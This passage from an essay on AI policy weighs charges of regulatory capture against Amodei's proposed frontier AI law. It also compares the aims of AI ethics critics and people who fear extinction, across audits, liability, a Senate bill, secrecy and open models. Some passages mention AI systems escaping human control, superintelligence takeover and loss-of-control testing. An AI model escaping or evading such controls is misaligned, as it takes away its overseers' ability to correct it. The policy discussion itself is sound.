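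Rules can favour large companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million. Legislators can avoid much of this by applying the rules only to the most powerful models. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's executive order put its strongest obligations on those models. He takes this as a sign of misplaced attention, but it also means the burden fell on the richest developers.

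Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) is a better test, because the law he proposes would bind his own company and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

Several facts fit the charge. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and a start-up has good reason to worry when the market leaders agree to limit competition. Amodei opposes a general pause, which would hurt Anthropic badly. His company already lets outsiders assess some of its work, so a law requiring every company to do so would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't.

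The power to block training is harder to explain this way. Officials would be most likely to use it on the most capable models, some of which Anthropic makes. A company that cared only about profit would normally prefer no law at all, and much of Silicon Valley took that position on California's catastrophe bill in 2024. But Amodei could be counting on officials never to use the power, or on Congress never to grant it. Supporting a law that has little chance of passing would do Anthropic no harm. Once there is a bill, his sincerity will be easier to judge by whether Anthropic's lobbyists try to weaken the parts that would bind the company.

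Gebru used the same phrase two months before Sacks did, while calling for more oversight of AI companies. If they are right about capture, the remedy could be a law that the companies did not help write.

### How far to discount a warning

Probability theory shows fairly exactly how a speaker's motives affect the weight of a warning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. An independent expert then raises the alarm, and this expert is four times as likely to do so if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. Now suppose the alarm comes instead from an executive who would have raised it whether or not the danger was real, to attract investors. The odds stay at 1 to 19, because the warning is not evidence either way. It would be evidence against the danger only if such warnings were more common when there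 was no danger.

Shared backers matter more when people treat the number of worried experts as evidence. Independent alarms of that strength from two experts would raise the 5% to about 46%. If the second expert simply learned the view from the first, the figure should stay close to 17%. O'Sullivan says that effective altruists' money has shaped what researchers study and whom governments hear from. To the extent that he is right, a long list of worried researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, and it is worth asking how each of them came to be worried.

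Another check is to ask people whose careers don't depend on AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction from AI much less likely than the AI experts did. This could mean that working in the field makes people too fearful, or that it teaches them about dangers others miss. But the superforecasters also ranked AI first among the possible causes of extinction. Distrust of insiders is therefore a better reason to doubt Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 than to doubt that AI belongs at the top of his ranking.

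## Do critics and those who fear extinction need different policies?

Anyone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to want outsiders to check the companies' work, whether they worry about biased hiring software or human extinction. But the critics and the people who fear extinction would want those outsiders to look for different things, and some measures against extinction would make the critics' work harder.

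### What the critics propose

Gebru and Torres want developers to give up on general intelligence and build systems for particular jobs. They note that engineers can test such systems by standard methods, in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a related case to machine-learning researchers. They think the emphasis on general AI makes it harder to set well-motivated goals, and they want goals to be more specific and more kinds of people to help choose them.

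AlgorithmWatch concentrates on systems already in use. Loi and colleagues describe its work on fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine whose rights a system might violate. These assessments are meant to compare risks systematically, state what the comparison leaves out, and draw on a wide range of people. The group also studies AI in particular places. During regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it found that language models' safeguards against election misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A company that tests its model in California could easily miss this failure. AlgorithmWatch's journalists also investigate data centres, discrimination by algorithms and the working conditions of people who train AI.

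These methods suit harms that investigators can observe and developers can then correct. They would be much less useful against a system that escaped human control the first time it went wrong.

Cremer and Kemp care most about who decides. They propose assemblies in which citizens from around the world deliberate about the futures they want, along with surveys and a more varied research field. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found in theory and in simulations that a diverse group can be more accurate than a uniform one whose members are individually better. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to superintelligence, where an assembly might never learn whether it was right. Cremer and Kemp argue more convincingly that voters who could die in a catastrophe have a strong reason to stop their leaders from risking one.

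Cremer and Kemp also ask why researchers so rarely consider stopping a dangerous technology. The usual advice is to develop protective technologies before risky ones. They doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which is which, and they see no reason to think that speeding up some inventions and slowing others worldwide would be easier than a ban.

### From a ban to a 90-day wait

Some people who fear extinction want a ban too. MIRI calls for an aggressive policy response, and tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 asked only for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary.

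Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

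1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
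4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily. Even a 90-day wait is shorter than the roughly 3.6 months that AI's time horizon takes to double, according to METR, so it would give evaluators some time but wouldn't stop capabilities from advancing.

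Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. MIRI disagrees with him mainly about whether they can. Pacing gives researchers time to learn to control a superintelligence, but if they can't learn to do so within a few years, a series of 90-day waits only postpones the disaster.

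The heads of OpenAI have moved some way towards MIRI's position. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

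### Can ordinary harms add up to extinction?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the split between the two agendas is a mistake. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

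Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and critics of longtermism already study several of the harms in it.

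The early steps are plausible, but the case for the last one is weak. Kasirzadeh uses Ord's definition of "existential risk", which has always included an unrecoverable collapse, so she hasn't widened the term. But she has to show that the collapse would be unrecoverable. Past civilisations have fallen without humanity dying out, and she replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage from a global shock would be permanent.

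It is even harder to see how her scenario would cause extinction. Ord knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, and blackouts and riots would do less damage than such a war. The scenario also includes people using AI to make deadlier pathogens, which might kill everyone, but Ord already lists engineered pandemics as a separate danger.

Kasirzadeh argues that a slow build-up of harms is in principle as plausible a route to catastrophe as a sudden takeover. That isn't an estimate of how likely either is. She acknowledges that researchers still need simulations, and ways to calculate how small risks combine.

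A weaker version of her idea is easier to defend. Accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe that falls short of extinction, or act as one of Ord's risk factors. If distrust and weakened institutions raised every risk in Ord's table by a tenth, his total would rise from 16.7% to about 18.3%, an increase of about 17 times his figure for nuclear war. Nobody has measured whether the effect is close to a tenth, but it wouldn't have to be large to matter.

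Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of regulation. Separate bodies would monitor AI in their own sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for trouble that could spread between banks. A central authority would oversee the most advanced systems, with international monitoring modelled on the control of nuclear weapons. This would give both sides something they want. But a regulator looking for early signs of collapse would have little reason to investigate one employer's hiring software, so the critics would still need rules that protect people from harms that pose no wider risk.

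### Rules that would serve both

Critics and those who fear extinction can agree most easily on outside audits. An evaluator with an employee's access to xAI might have discovered before New Year 2026 that Grok would undress people in photographs, and could have tested the same model for help with biological weapons. Amodei's list of dangers to test for leaves out discrimination and emotional manipulation, but legislators could add them without creating another inspection agency. Audits of developers wouldn't be enough for Derek Mobley, though, because whether a screening tool discriminates also depends on how employers use it. Checking that use would require something like AlgorithmWatch's impact assessments.

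Liability, the obligation to pay for harm one has caused, would address the critics' concerns better than the risk of extinction. Adam Raine's parents can sue OpenAI, but nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability might still reduce the risk of extinction by making companies more careful about smaller accidents with similar causes, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system.

Both sides also include people who don't want anyone to build a general superintelligence. On this question, Torres and MIRI are closer to each other than either is to Amodei. But Gebru and Torres's principle would also count against today's chatbots, which have no single defined job, while a ban on superintelligence would still allow companies to sell them.

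A system with a defined job can still be harmful. Kasirzadeh cites researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals who investigated whether drug-discovery AI could be used to design toxic compounds like the nerve agent VX. Engineers can test how well such software serves its purpose, but they would also have to test what else people could do with it.

### A bill in the Senate

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill on the most capable AI models but had not yet published a text, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). One of them, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. This provision could serve both critics and those who fear extinction, because experts who can examine whether a model helps with weapons can also examine how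 it treats a suicidal teenager.

The proposed duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, would serve only those who fear extinction. It would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover a teenager's suicide or a rejected job application, however careless the company had been.

The draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on which laws it covered, people could lose existing protections against everyday harms in exchange for a federal law about catastrophes. A House bill had offered a similar exchange in June. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year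 preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group was also dissatisfied because it thought the plan did too little about advanced AI.

By early December, Congress had passed neither bill. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### Where the aims conflict

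Secrecy is one source of conflict. Amodei wants strong security for companies' algorithmic secrets and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wants a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. Under his outline, companies would share key sensitive information with evaluators or regulators, but the public might never see it. AlgorithmWatch's investigations, by contrast, depend on publishing the findings.

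Some of this conflict is avoidable. A researcher can check what a chatbot tells voters without seeing its weights, and publishing the chatbot's error rate does little to help a thief. But a company that may withhold dangerous information will be tempted to withhold embarrassing information too. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States built up unprecedented secrecy around nuclear weapons. They think this secrecy did little to stop the weapons from spreading but weakened democratic control over the military.

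People also disagree about limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Sacks objects that Amodei's rules would not work for the many businesses with small custom models. A law that covered only frontier models would exempt most of those businesses, but it would also exempt smaller open models whose safeguards people can remove. Restricting those models would leave more power with the few companies that Gebru and Torres already distrust. But removing safeguards helps people who make fake nude pictures as well as people who want to make a virus, so a critic could reasonably favour some restrictions.

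The power to block a model worries some people because governments have used past emergencies to expand their own powers. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers had higher death tolls, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster.

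Amodei's proposal is milder than that. He wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process, and the Senate draft would let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. Enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require more power. Inspectors might be able to enforce a ban while training needs enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on ordinary computers, enforcement would start to resemble the surveillance Bostrom has considered, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp reject that surveillance but favour considering bans, so they share this enforcement problem with MIRI.

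Regulators also have a limited number of people who can examine a large AI model. If an agency has 30 of them and assigns 25 to weapons and loss of control, only five are left for everything else. Kasirzadeh's sector regulators could take on some of the work, but they would need people with the same skills.

Legislators also have limited time, and they sometimes spend it on present harms first. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, cancelled a session scheduled before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety.
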